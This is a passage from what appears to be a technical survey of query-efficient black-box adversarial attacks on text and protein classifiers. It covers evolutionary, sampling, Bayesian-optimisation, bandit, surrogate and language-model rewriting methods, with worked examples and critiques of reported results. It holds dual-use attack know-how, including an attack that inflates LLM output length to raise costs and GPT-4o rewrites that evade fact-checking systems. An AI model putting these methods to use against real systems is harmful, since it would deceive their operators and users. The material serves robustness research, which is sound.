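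It can be hard to tell how much crossover contributes to a genetic attack. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic attack to cut BERT's accuracy on single-sentence film reviews from 84.2 to 19.5 per cent, while BAE cut it to 36.5. Their attack used more queries on average (133, against 63 for BAE) and changed more of the words (21 per cent, against 14). It also had no minimum similarity, so part of its advantage may come from a larger feasible set. The paper gives the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Building even a population of 20 can take 100 mutations, because each candidate starts with up to five, and each mutation tests several substitutes. Since the attacks averaged only 133 queries, many probably succeeded before any crossover.

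### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) also maintains a population, but its candidates, called particles, move towards the best positions found so far. In a continuous space, a particle's position x and velocity v change as follows:

v ← ωv + c_1 r_1 (p − x) + c_2 r_2 (g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position this particle has visited and g is the best that any particle has visited. The inertia ω sets how much of the old velocity remains, c_1 and c_2 set the strength of the pulls toward p and g, and r_1 and r_2 are random numbers.

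An attacker can't add a velocity to a word. In the version by Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, velocity instead determines the probability of a change. Each word in each particle has its own v, and when the particle moves towards a better text, it copies that text's word at this position with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

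This is 50 per cent when v is 0, 73 per cent when v is 1 and 27 per cent when v is −1. The velocity changes according to

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)],

where I is 1 if the two texts have the same word at that position and −1 if they differ.

As printed, this rule makes a particle less likely to copy words it lacks than words it already has, whereas in the continuous version a greater distance produces a stronger pull. If v is 0 and ω is 0.8, a word that differs from both best texts gets a velocity of −0.4 and a 40 per cent chance of being replaced by theirs. A word that already matches both gets a 60 per cent chance, but copying it changes nothing. Reversing the signs of I would restore the behaviour of the continuous version.

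In each round, a particle may first move towards the best text it has found and then towards the best text any particle has found. During the search, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probability of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore separately at first and gather later. Mutation then changes a random word with probability 1 − 2m, where m is the share of words already changed. This probability falls from 1 for an unchanged text to 0 for a text with half its words changed.

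Mutation is especially important in the four-word example. Because d lowers T in every text without c, the best texts rarely contain d unless they already contain c. A particle with c is therefore unlikely to get d by copying and has to get it from mutation.

Zang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each of three datasets with 60 particles and at most 20 rounds. They did not set a separate query budget, but an attack could change at most a quarter of the words. Substitutes came either from WordNet, which lists about three synonyms per word, or from HowNet, a dictionary that describes meanings in terms of basic units and offers 11 to 14 substitutes per word. The success rates against BERT were:

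| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | PSO | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | PSO | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On SST-2 and SNLI, having more substitutes improved the success rate more than switching from genetic search to PSO did. The table omits genetic search with HowNet because all six of its published figures, three for BERT and three for a recurrent network, are identical to those for PSO with another source of substitutes. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

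Successful attacks did not always preserve the text's meaning. Human readers agreed with the original label for 72 per cent of the altered SST-2 reviews that BERT misclassified, compared with 90 per cent of unaltered reviews.

### Random local search and simulated annealing

Random local search modifies a single text. At each step, it replaces a random word with a random substitute, or restores the original word, and submits the result. It keeps the new text if the score is higher and otherwise returns to the old one. Each step uses one query, far fewer than a typical round of full greedy search.

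In the four-word example with a limit of two changes, greedy search always ends at {a, b}. Random local search succeeds if it accepts c first and d second, which happens in one run out of nine. In the other eight, it accepts a or b and gets stuck at a local optimum.

An attacker can require a minimum gain from each step so that the search doesn't use up its queries on tiny improvements. Liu and colleagues use this idea to limit the number of queries in their local search, which always makes the best available change. If each accepted step must raise a probability by at least 0.01, the search can accept at most 100 steps, because a probability can't exceed 1.

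Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a lower score, which lets the search leave a local optimum. A common rule accepts a loss of size L with probability

e^(−L/θ),

where θ is called the temperature. From {a, b}, exchanging b for c lowers T by 0.05, and exchanging a for d then produces {c, d}. At a temperature of 0.05, the search accepts the first exchange 37 per cent of the time. At 0.01 it does so less than 1 per cent of the time, and at 0.5 about 90 per cent. The highest temperature makes it easy to escape, but the search would also accept a loss of 0.20 two times out of three, so it would wander almost at random.

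In simulated annealing, the temperature starts high and gradually falls. *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) applies a version to images in which the temperature also affects how far the search jumps. Cooling too quickly leaves the search stuck, but cooling slowly takes more queries.

### Metropolis–Hastings sampling

Random local search tries to climb. Metropolis–Hastings sampling instead tries to visit texts in chosen proportions, so that good texts come up often and poor ones occasionally. Let π(x) be the desired share of visits to text x, and g(x' | x) the probability of proposing x' when the search is at x. The search accepts the proposal with probability

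α(x' | x) = min{1, [π(x') g(x | x')] / [π(x) g(x' | x)]}.

If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the g terms cancel and the search always accepts a text with a higher π. It accepts a text with half the current π with probability 1/2. The g terms correct for uneven proposals. Suppose "good" and "fine" should appear equally often, but the search proposes "good" nine times as often as "fine". It then accepts a change from "fine" to "good" only one time in nine, and always accepts the reverse.

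The attacker doesn't need to know the exact shares. Computing them requires dividing by a total over all possible texts, which is usually too large to compute. That total cancels in the ratio π(x')/π(x), as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) shows for texts that must follow a grammar.

To see why the rule gives the right proportions, multiply the share of visits to x by the chance of moving from there to x':

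π(x) g(x' | x) α(x' | x) = min{π(x) g(x' | x), π(x') g(x | x')}

The right-hand side stays the same if x and x' are swapped, so moves in the two directions balance and the proportions persist once the search has reached them. This property is called detailed balance. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023), another text attack based on this method, also relies on it. The proposals must also let the search reach every text and not trap it in a fixed cycle.

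For the 11 texts with at most two changes, making π proportional to T would give {c, d} 22 per cent of visits in the long run, up from 9 per cent if all texts were equally common. Using T to the fifth power would raise this to 83 per cent. But with even proposals, it would also lower the chance of accepting the exchange of b for c in {a, b} from 86 to 46 per cent, so the search might take longer to reach {c, d}.

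An attacker needs only one success, so the exact proportions in which sentences are sampled may not matter. *R&R* (2021) omits a term from the acceptance ratio and reports that the resulting bias towards high-scoring sentences makes the attack more effective.

In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) made π proportional to the product of the text's probability under a language model and the attacked model's probability for a wrong label. Their search could replace, insert or delete words. For each replacement or insertion, it used language models to pick 30 likely words, then queried the attacked model on them. On SNLI, it succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time with 682 queries on average, compared with 76.8 per cent and 972 queries for the genetic attack. On IMDB, both succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time with about 1,400 queries.

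Yoo and colleagues criticise this comparison because the new attack had no constraint on meaning, and they could not replicate its results. One of the published examples changes "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car". The original follows from a description of a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, but the altered sentence does not, so the model's changed answer was correct.

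### The cross-entropy method

Instead of moving from one text to another, the cross-entropy method learns which words to choose. Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, give each word a table of probabilities for its permitted forms, which are equally likely at first. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 100 complete texts, choosing each word independently from its table.
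2. Query the model on each text and calculate its score.
3. Set a threshold at the median score, so that about half the texts pass.
4. Replace each probability in the tables with the share of passing texts that contain that form.

After up to 50 rounds, the attack builds its final text from the most likely form of each word.

With score feedback, the search rates each candidate text by multiplying the fall in the correct class's probability by the text's similarity to the original. Lowering that probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, doesn't improve the rating, because at 1/K some other class must already be at least as likely. This limit discourages unnecessary changes, although with more than two classes the model may already be wrong before the probability falls to 1/K.

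Suppose an attacker with no limit on changes draws each of the 16 texts in the four-word example once and ranks them by T. Among the best eight, six change a, five change b, six change c and five change d. The probability of changing d therefore rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent, even though changing d alone is harmful. This happens because the method scores complete texts, and many of the best change both c and d.

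With a limit of two changes, however, d's share falls from 36 to 20 per cent if the attacker draws each of the 11 feasible texts once and keeps the best five. Only one of the five changes d, because the limit leaves fewer texts in which d appears with c. The tables also treat words as independent, so they can't record that c and d work only together. An attacker should therefore check every draw for success instead of relying on the final tables.

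Label-only feedback causes another problem. A misleading text's score is its similarity to the original, and every other text scores zero. If more than half the texts in a round score zero, the median is also zero, so every text passes. The next tables then copy the sample, including its random fluctuations. The first round avoids this by using a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Ni and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-based classifiers. The success rates were:

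| Texts | PSO, with scores | Cross-entropy, with scores | Cross-entropy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 93.4% | 98.0% | 36.9% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 96.6% | 96.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 99.1% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

With access to scores, the cross-entropy attack changed 11.0 per cent of the words in news stories, compared with 21.6 per cent for PSO. The cross-entropy attack only used substitutes that appeared in both a language model's predictions and a HowNet-based thesaurus, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method. In a separate test where both searches had the same objective, the cross-entropy method still had the higher success rate.

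In a targeted test on texts labelled by emotion, the attack succeeded against BERT 35.7 per cent of the time when it used scores and 34.2 per cent when it used only labels. Against another classifier, the rates were 63.2 and 60.7 per cent. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table.

A full run could take 100 × 50 = 5,000 queries. The paper reports time rather than query counts. With scores, the method takes an average of 3.2 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 166.9 for PSO. A full run in 3.2 seconds would require more than 1,500 queries a second, so many runs may have stopped early or repeated earlier texts.

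### Sampling before querying

The cross-entropy method queries the model on each draw. LBA, which Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed for label-only attacks with small budgets, screens each candidate before querying. The search starts from a text that already misleads the model, found by the same random word replacement that Maheshwary and colleagues use. LBA then picks one of the changed positions and proposes a random synonym there. It uses an acceptance ratio based on Metropolis–Hastings to decide whether to move to the new text and query the model.

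The ratio uses π(x') = A(x') × Q(x'), which combines observed and prior information. A reflects what earlier queries revealed. If n_j is the number of misleading texts found so far in which position j was changed, a proposal at that position gets

A = e^(n_j) / (e^(n_1) + e^(n_2) + … + e^(n_W)).

One extra observation multiplies a position's weight by 2.7, and five multiply it by 148, so a few early successes could dominate the search.

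Q measures quality without querying the attacked model. It gives 50 per cent of its weight to keeping the number of changed words low, 25 per cent to similarity of meaning, 15 per cent to grammar and 10 per cent to perplexity. As printed, the last term rewards higher perplexity, presumably because of a sign error. When LBA finds a misleading text, it also tries to restore more of the original words.

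LBA keeps updating π from the observed counts, so it does not meet the usual assumption that π is fixed. LBA also considers only the positions changed in the starting text. If that text changes only positions a and b, the search can never reach {c, d}.

Guo and colleagues tested 500 texts from each of four datasets and counted the queries needed to find the starting text toward the budget. The table shows the share of words changed in attacks on BERT with the smallest budgets. *TextHoaxer* is a label-only attack whose developers argue that keeping many candidates gives poor results when queries are scarce.

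| Texts | Queries | Success rate | Maheshwary and colleagues | TextHoaxer | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| News stories | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| IMDB reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 4.2% |

All three attacks use the same starting method and therefore have the same success rate, so LBA's advantage is in stealth. With the largest budgets, from 150 queries for single-sentence reviews to 1,000 for IMDB, it changed 12.1, 12.7, 6.6 and 3.7 per cent of the words, in the order of the table. The best label-only rivals changed 14.4, 14.9, 11.3 and 8.8 per cent, so they came close to LBA on the two kinds of short text but not on the longer reviews.

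The observed information seems to help. On single-sentence reviews, 28.8 per cent of accepted candidates misled the model when LBA used both parts, compared with 21.8 per cent when it used Q alone. Against GPT-4o with 50 queries, LBA succeeded on 71.7 per cent of these reviews but changed 19.8 per cent of the words. Ten volunteers who read altered reviews from the attack on BERT agreed with the original sentiment only 70 per cent of the time.

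### Exploring widely on a limited budget

With a fixed query budget, a larger population gets fewer generations. If each mutation takes four queries, a budget of 1,000 allows four generations of 60 candidates or 25 generations of 10. Crossover leaves the average number of changes the same when each position comes from either parent with equal probability, and each mutation adds at most one change. Candidates in the larger population therefore end with about four changes on average, which may not be enough for a long review.

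A small population can make more successive changes, but it loses variety sooner, and crossover can't restore a change that no parent has. In the four-word example, suppose the first population contains the four single changes in equal proportions. Selection then picks no parent with d about 24 per cent of the time in a population of ten, but less than once in 10,000 times in a population of 60.

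Even small populations can take a lot of computation to search. *Improving Stability Estimates* used only ten candidates and ten generations because of limited computing power, and its genetic search still took about 250 per cent more time than greedy search.

The number of queries also depends on the type of search. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the genetic attack takes on the order of gpT queries, for g generations of p candidates with T substitutes per word. Their version of PSO tests substitutes for all W words in each particle, so it takes on the order of gpWT. For 20 generations of 60 candidates, a 20-word text and five substitutes per word, these formulas give 6,000 and 120,000 queries. The actual numbers are usually lower because a search stops when it succeeds.

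More samples bring diminishing returns in the cross-entropy method too. Ni and colleagues tried between 10 and 500 texts per round and found little improvement beyond 100. They also varied the share of texts that pass the threshold and got the best results when half passed. A smaller share makes the tables change faster but bases them on fewer texts, so a useful word can disappear by chance.

Mutating more often reintroduces lost words, but it can also undo useful combinations and push a text over its limit on changes. PSO's rule reduces this risk by mutating heavily changed texts less often.

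An attacker can also restart a search that gets stuck. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, then r runs succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)^r.

Random local search succeeds in one run out of nine in the four-word example, so at least one of ten runs would succeed 69 per cent of the time.

Restarts might also have narrowed the gap in Alzantot and colleagues' experiment. If each run of the version without a population had a 52 per cent chance of success on every review, at least one of five runs would succeed on about 97 per cent of reviews, the same as the genetic attack. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a run is more likely to fail on a review where an earlier run failed.

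## Using a learned model to choose the next query

Most of the searches described so far use each answer mainly to decide whether to keep a text. An attacker can instead fit a statistical model to all the answers received and use it to predict the scores of other texts. These predictions take computing time but no queries.

### Bayesian optimisation over words

Bayesian optimisation alternates between fitting a model that predicts each candidate's score, with a measure of uncertainty, and submitting the candidates that look most promising given both. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) applies this to text. A candidate's score is the attacked model's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. The attack tries to raise this difference, which reaches zero when the model errs.

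Their statistical model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The more words two texts share, the more strongly it assumes their scores are correlated. A function called the kernel sets this relationship:

K(s, s') = σ_f² × the product over all positions i of exp(−D_i/β_i)

D_i is 1 if texts s and s' differ at position i and 0 otherwise. The signal variance σ_f² sets how widely scores vary, and β_i sets how much position i matters. Identical texts have a correlation of 1, and each differing word multiplies it by exp(−1/β_i). That factor is 0.90 for an unimportant word with a β_i of 10 and 0.14 for an important word with a β_i of 0.5. The attack re-estimates every β_i as it receives more answers, whereas TextFooler ranks the words once at the start.

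The simplest case shows how the predictions work. If the average score is η and the attacker has queried one text, with score y, then a text whose correlation with it is r has

predicted score = η + r(y − η)

standard deviation = σ_f √(1 − r²).

Suppose η is 0.20 and y is 0.40. Changing only the unimportant word gives a predicted score of 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43σ_f. Changing only the important word gives 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.99σ_f, so the query reveals almost nothing about the resulting text. With more queries, the calculation also accounts for correlations among the queried texts.

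An acquisition function then combines prediction and uncertainty into one number for each candidate. Lee and colleagues use expected improvement,

EI(s) = E[max(g(s) − g*, 0)],

where g(s) is the unknown score of s and g* is the best score so far. Suppose g* is −0.10. A candidate with a predicted score of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.020. Another with a worse prediction of −0.15 but a standard deviation of 0.12 has 0.027, so the attacker would try it first.

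The attack considers only texts one change away from the best text so far. It takes the 100 with the highest expected improvement and submits four that differ from each other as much as possible. Against a recurrent network that sorts news stories, this succeeded 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent when the attack submitted the top four.

A Gaussian process can't predict an interaction that doesn't show up in its data. Suppose an attacker in the four-word example wants to raise T and has queried the original and the four single changes. Let each changed word multiply the correlation by 0.6, and let η be 0.15, the average of the five scores. The model then predicts a T of 0.26 for {a, b} and 0.11 for {c, d}, the lowest of the six pairs. All six predictions are equally uncertain, so expected improvement ranks {c, d} last, even though it is the only successful pair.

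Lee and colleagues instead start by querying random texts in which many words may have changed, so some may contain both c and d.

### Long texts and the final clean-up

The longer the text, the more queries the model needs to estimate how much each position matters. Fitting the model also takes longer, because fitting time grows with the cube of the number of past queries. With ten times as many queries, fitting takes about a thousand times as long.

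To reduce the first problem, Lee and colleagues divide the text into blocks of 40 consecutive words and work on one block at a time. They delete each block in turn and start with the one whose deletion changes the score most. On later passes, they order the blocks by the sum of 1/β_i over their positions. Each pass over a block is allowed as many queries as there are single substitutions available in it, which is 200 for 40 words with five substitutes each.

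To reduce the computation needed to fit the model, they fit it to only a sample of the queries made while working on that block. The sample starts with a random past query and repeatedly adds the query furthest from its nearest neighbour in the sample, so it contains few near-duplicates.

Dividing the text into blocks can separate two changes that help only together, and the search may then reject each one because the other is missing. The stored scores for a block can also go out of date when the search changes words elsewhere.

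The search for a misleading text ignores the number of changes, so a final step removes as many as it can. It repeatedly looks for another misleading text that is closer to the original and differs from the current one in at most two places. The step ends after a set number of queries in a row fail, between 20 and 200 depending on the experiment.

### Results on text and proteins

Lee and colleagues compared their attack with several others on 500 examples per dataset, giving each pair of attacks the same substitutes. In this table of results against BERT, the first figure in each cell is for the rival and the second is for Bayesian optimisation:

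| Texts | Rival | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | TextFooler | 84.7% → 96.0% | 24.9% → 18.9% | 346 → 154 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | TextFooler | 89.2% → 95.7% | 20.0% → 16.9% | 115 → 67 |
| Yelp reviews | TextFooler | 93.5% → 99.8% | 11.1% → 9.6% | 461 → 319 |
| IMDB reviews | TextFooler | 99.1% → 99.6% | 8.6% → 6.1% | 712 → 339 |
| News stories | PSO | 67.2% → 70.8% | 21.2% → 15.5% | 65,860 → 5,176 |
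| IMDB reviews | PSO | 100% → 100% | 3.8% → 3.3% | 113,343 → 352 |

Bayesian optimisation was at least as good on every measure, but the statistical model may not account for all the queries saved. TextFooler's word ranking takes about 136 queries for an average Yelp review, while ranking blocks takes four. Ranking blocks instead of words could therefore explain 132 of the 142 queries saved on Yelp, but only about 38 of the 192 saved on news stories, which average 39 words.

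The same attack works on proteins, which are sequences of amino acids. Lee and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict whether a protein is an enzyme and, if so, what kind. They allowed substitutions between amino acids that experiments had found to be fairly interchangeable. When the task was to predict whether a protein is an enzyme, the attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time with 285 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time with 619. The proteins average 411 amino acids, so a ranking step that needs fewer queries could explain the whole reduction in queries, though not the higher success rate.

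A test on one of the protein classifiers shows how the size of the blocks affects the result:

| Block size | Success rate | Changed, before clean-up | Queries, before clean-up | Changed, after clean-up | Queries, after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.6% | 3.5% | 186 | 1.7% | 428 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 9.3% | 105 | 2.3% | 293 |
| 80 | 100% | 25.1% | 57 | 2.6% | 403 |

With large blocks, the attack quickly finds a misleading sequence that differs from the original in a quarter of its positions. The clean-up then reverses most of those changes and uses 86 per cent of the queries. An attacker who doesn't need stealth could skip the clean-up.

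### Other ways to model the scores

Lee and colleagues' kernel treats all substitutes for a word as equally different. If an attacker has replaced "film" with "movie", the result is no more useful for predicting the effect of "flick" than the result for the original text. Later methods measure distance between embeddings instead, so a result for one word also helps predict the effects of words with similar meanings. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) measures distance between continuous features of whole texts and keeps the earlier method of sampling past queries.

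*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings of individual tokens. The attacker adds text to a question to make a language model write a needlessly long answer, which costs the model's operator money. The acquisition function is an upper confidence bound, the predicted score plus a multiple of its standard deviation. On school mathematics problems, the attack increased the average length of answers from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from 424 to 7,847 tokens. The best rival method reached 1,457 tokens, and a version of the attack with access to gradients reached 13,346.

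Bayesian optimisation produced longer answers than every competing method in eight of nine model-dataset combinations. But the search relies on the model's next-token probabilities, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Miao and colleagues did not compare their kernel with Lee and colleagues' on the same task, so the benefit of using embeddings remains unclear.

General optimisation research offers other models. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) separates two problems: building a model over categories and finding the candidate that scores highest under that model. For the second, Lee and colleagues always search among texts one change away from the best text. Casmopolitan, a method described in *MOCA-HESP* (2025), instead widens the search area after successes and narrows it after failures.

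A simpler model can make predictions with less compute. *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (2026) shows that one common kernel for categories amounts to linear regression, in which each choice adds a fixed amount to the score. This model can't represent an interaction, but it may still help find one. Fitted to all 16 rows of the four-word example, it adds 0.275 for c, 0.175 for d, 0.15 for a and 0.10 for b, so it correctly ranks {c, d} as the best pair. Fitted only to the original and the four single changes, it ranks {c, d} last, so the choice of training queries matters as much here as the choice of model.

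The tree-structured Parzen estimator divides past candidates into a better and a worse group and favours choices that are more common in the better one, rather than predicting scores. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator Can Solve Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization More Efficiently* (2025) adapts it to let users specify that some categories are closer than others, and to reduce excessive exploration when there are many combinations. Bayesian methods can also tune the settings of an existing attack. *Claudini* (2026) compares this approach with an AI agent that designs new search algorithms.

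### Bandit methods

A simpler method, the bandit, tracks the average reward for each option, or arm, instead of making a prediction for each text. PivotAttack uses a bandit to compare groups of words. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduces FEAT, which uses a bandit to choose which input feature to change.

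Each arm in FEAT is one feature, such as a word in a review or an entry in a log. Pulling the arm means changing that feature, and the reward is the highest score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, plus 1 to keep it from being negative. After t rounds, a feature that the attack has tried n times gets an upper confidence bound of

average reward + √(α × variance of rewards × log t / n) + log t / n,

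where α controls how strongly the search favours uncertain features. The attack changes the feature with the highest bound. Suppose that after 12 rounds it has tried one feature ten times, with an average reward of 1.10, and another twice, with an average of 1.00. If both variances are 0.01 and α is 3, the bounds are 1.43 and 2.44. The attack picks the second feature because it has tried it so rarely.

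In an attack, unlike in an ordinary bandit problem, rewards can depend on earlier choices, as with c and d in the four-word example. FEAT therefore discards its averages and starts again after a number of rounds equal to about a third of the permitted changes.

With six permitted changes, the attack runs only two rounds between restarts. It tests each selected feature once at every restart, so all features have the same bonus in the first round and the rule picks the one with the highest reward. With so few rounds, FEAT has little chance to behave differently from greedy search.

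FEAT also uses gradients to select the features it tests, so it needs white-box access. A black-box version, FEAT-B, picks them at random. Bao and colleagues compared both with a greedy method that tests each new feature together with every subset of the features it has already changed:

| Data | Permitted changes | Greedy, black-box | FEAT-B, black-box | FEAT, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 6 | 97%, 24,000 queries | 90%, 2,057 queries | 97%, 887 queries |
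| Network attack reports | 5 | 80%, 37,000 queries | 74%, 2,500 queries | 92%, 111 queries |
| Windows programs | 14 | 88%, 213,256 queries | 87%, 9,959 queries | 91%, 5,923 queries |
| Medical records | 6 | 84%, 58,000 queries | 94%, 7,108 queries | 94%, 20 queries |

The greedy method used 8 to 21 times as many queries as FEAT-B, but FEAT-B's success rate was similar or only slightly lower on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, medical records, FEAT-B's success rate was higher, possibly because some of the greedy method's attacks, which averaged 482 seconds, reached the 1,000-second limit.

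The reduction in queries looks smaller when compared with TextFooler, which succeeded 88 per cent of the time on the Yelp reviews with 167 queries, although it probably used different substitutes. The gap between FEAT and FEAT-B suggests that choosing good features to test, which requires gradients, matters a great deal. The attacks limited only the number of changes, so some of the altered medical records and programs might be impossible in practice.

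### Ranking candidates with a surrogate

A Gaussian process learns only from the target model's responses. An attacker may also have a surrogate model trained beforehand, perhaps on public data for the same task. The attacker can score thousands of candidates with the surrogate, submit only the best to the target model, and use the responses to refine the ranking. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* calls this combination a hybrid attack, while a transfer-based attack uses only the surrogate to construct the altered input.

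Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates mislead the attacked model. Drawing candidates at random takes 20 queries on average to find one. If the surrogate's top 100 contain 20 of the 50, drawing at random from those 100 takes five queries on average. If the top 100 contain five, the ranking doesn't help, and if they contain fewer, the search is slower than drawing from all 1,000.

The review measures how well successes carry over by the transfer rate:

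transfer rate = candidates that mislead both models / candidates that mislead the surrogate.

If an attack misleads the surrogate on 80 of 100 inputs and the attacked model on 20 of those 80, its transfer rate is 25 per cent, but its success rate over all inputs is 20 per cent. Reporting only the transfer rate would leave out the 20 inputs for which the attacker had no candidate to submit.

A surrogate can agree with the model under attack on nearly every input an attacker checks and still be wrong about the ones that succeed. In the four-word example, a surrogate that lacks the term 0.45cd would give the correct T for 12 of the 16 candidates, including the original and all four single changes. The four it gets wrong are the four targeted successes, so even an exhaustive search on the surrogate would not reveal them. Of the six pairs, the surrogate would rank {c, d} last.

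*Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on search rankings, points out that candidates chosen with a surrogate can fail on the target because the two models differ in design or training data. Searching hard on the surrogate can make this worse, since the top candidates may owe their scores to its quirks. An attacker can guard against this by submitting a varied set of top candidates and moving on to others if several fail.

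Surrogates may be more reliable for finding important words than for predicting the effect of a particular substitute, much as gradients were in Lei and colleagues' tests. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) describes an attack that ranks words using attention models, which learn how much weight to give each word and were trained on other classification datasets. The attack used at least 33 per cent fewer queries than TextFooler and lost less than two percentage points in success rate.

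Lee and colleagues did even better by learning from the attacked model's own outputs. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from WordNet, their attack succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with 271 queries, compared with 92.6 per cent and 389 queries for the attack that used existing attention models.

### Language models as generators

All these methods choose from a list of permitted changes, whereas a language model can rewrite a whole sentence. It can change a noun and its verb together, which avoids the ungrammatical intermediate texts that block some word-by-word searches. If its rewrites are usually fluent and preserve the meaning, most candidates will satisfy those constraints before the attacker makes a query.

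However, the attacker can find only texts that the generator is likely to write. Suppose a generator for the four-word example changes c in 30 per cent of its texts and d, independently, in 1 per cent. Three texts in 1,000 will contain both changes, so the attacker needs to generate 333 on average to get one. Generating texts uses no queries, but the attacker doesn't know which ones to submit. Asking the generator for more variety may help, but it may also produce more texts that fail the constraints.

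Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, use the attacked model's scores to guide a sentence generator. The generator is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers and a decoder turns such a list back into a sentence. The attack adds random noise to the original sentence's numbers, decodes the results into new sentences and queries the model on those sentences. It then shifts the average of the noise, μ, towards values that gave better sentences.

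The size of the shift comes from an estimated gradient. If μ is a single number, the noise values δ_1 to δ_p have variance σ², and L_i is the loss for the ith sentence (lower is better), the estimate is

(1/p) × the sum over i of L_i(δ_i − μ)/σ².

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and noise values of 1 and −1 give losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The estimated gradient is (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2. The attack moves against the gradient, so it raises μ towards the lower loss. Each sentence is still discrete, but the average loss over many random sentences changes smoothly with μ, so the attacker can adjust μ in small steps. The loss also includes a penalty for changing the original meaning.

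Against BERT, this attack succeeded on 81.2 per cent of news stories, 62.2 per cent of IMDB reviews and 66.9 per cent of Yelp reviews. An earlier attack that used the scores only to choose among finished paraphrases succeeded on 75.2, 54.7 and 52.8 per cent. The new attack's sentences were also closer in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.72 on news stories, compared with 0.56 for the earlier attack. The two attacks used different generators, so these results don't show how much steering itself helped.

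### Ten queries with yes-or-no answers

A system that returns only a verdict gives a generator much less information. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested four systems that look up evidence and judge whether a claim is true or false. The attacker had ten queries for each of 500 political claims.

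One copy of GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and another used the earlier results to revise the instructions for the next attempt. Each rewrite had to pass automatic checks for fluency and for keeping the claim's meaning. In the published procedure, every rewrite used a query, even if it failed a check.

The researchers also ran the rewriter with fixed instructions, and tested four older attacks that change words or characters. The older attacks need scores, so they worked on a surrogate classifier. These are the success rates, with the best of the older attacks for each system:

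| Attacked system | Best older attack, through a surrogate | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

Revising the instructions added two to ten percentage points, so most of the success came from the rewriting itself. The largest gain was against ICL, although Perplexity was harder to mislead, which conflicts with Bethany and colleagues' claim that revision helped most against the most robust systems. The figures for ClaimBuster, an older system, are hard to compare with the rest because the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

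The small gains from revision are unsurprising because the answers provide so little information. The attack stops at its first success, so before each revision the only information from the answers is that every earlier attempt failed. A run has 11 possible outcomes, a success on one of the ten attempts or none at all, so the answers provide at most 3.5 bits of information. The automatic checks add feedback only about the quality of the rewrite.

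The older attacks' low success rates show that changes that fooled this surrogate rarely fooled the newer systems, but not how well word changes would work with direct access to those systems. The older attacks were also limited to ten queries. If that limit included queries to the surrogate, TextFooler could not even have ranked all the words in a typical claim. The evidence that rewrites kept their meaning comes from automatic checks, which the researchers calibrated on 200 other pairs of claims rated by three people.

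### Training a generator in advance

An attacker who expects to alter many texts can train a generator to produce misleading ones directly. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes changes, receives a reward based on the result and becomes more likely to repeat changes that worked. Bethany and colleagues cite XARELLO, which attacks misinformation detectors in this way and needs access to the detector's probabilities. Bigdeli and colleagues describe RL-MARA, which uses a surrogate ranking model to learn a sequence of changes to words, phrases and sentences that raise a document's rank.

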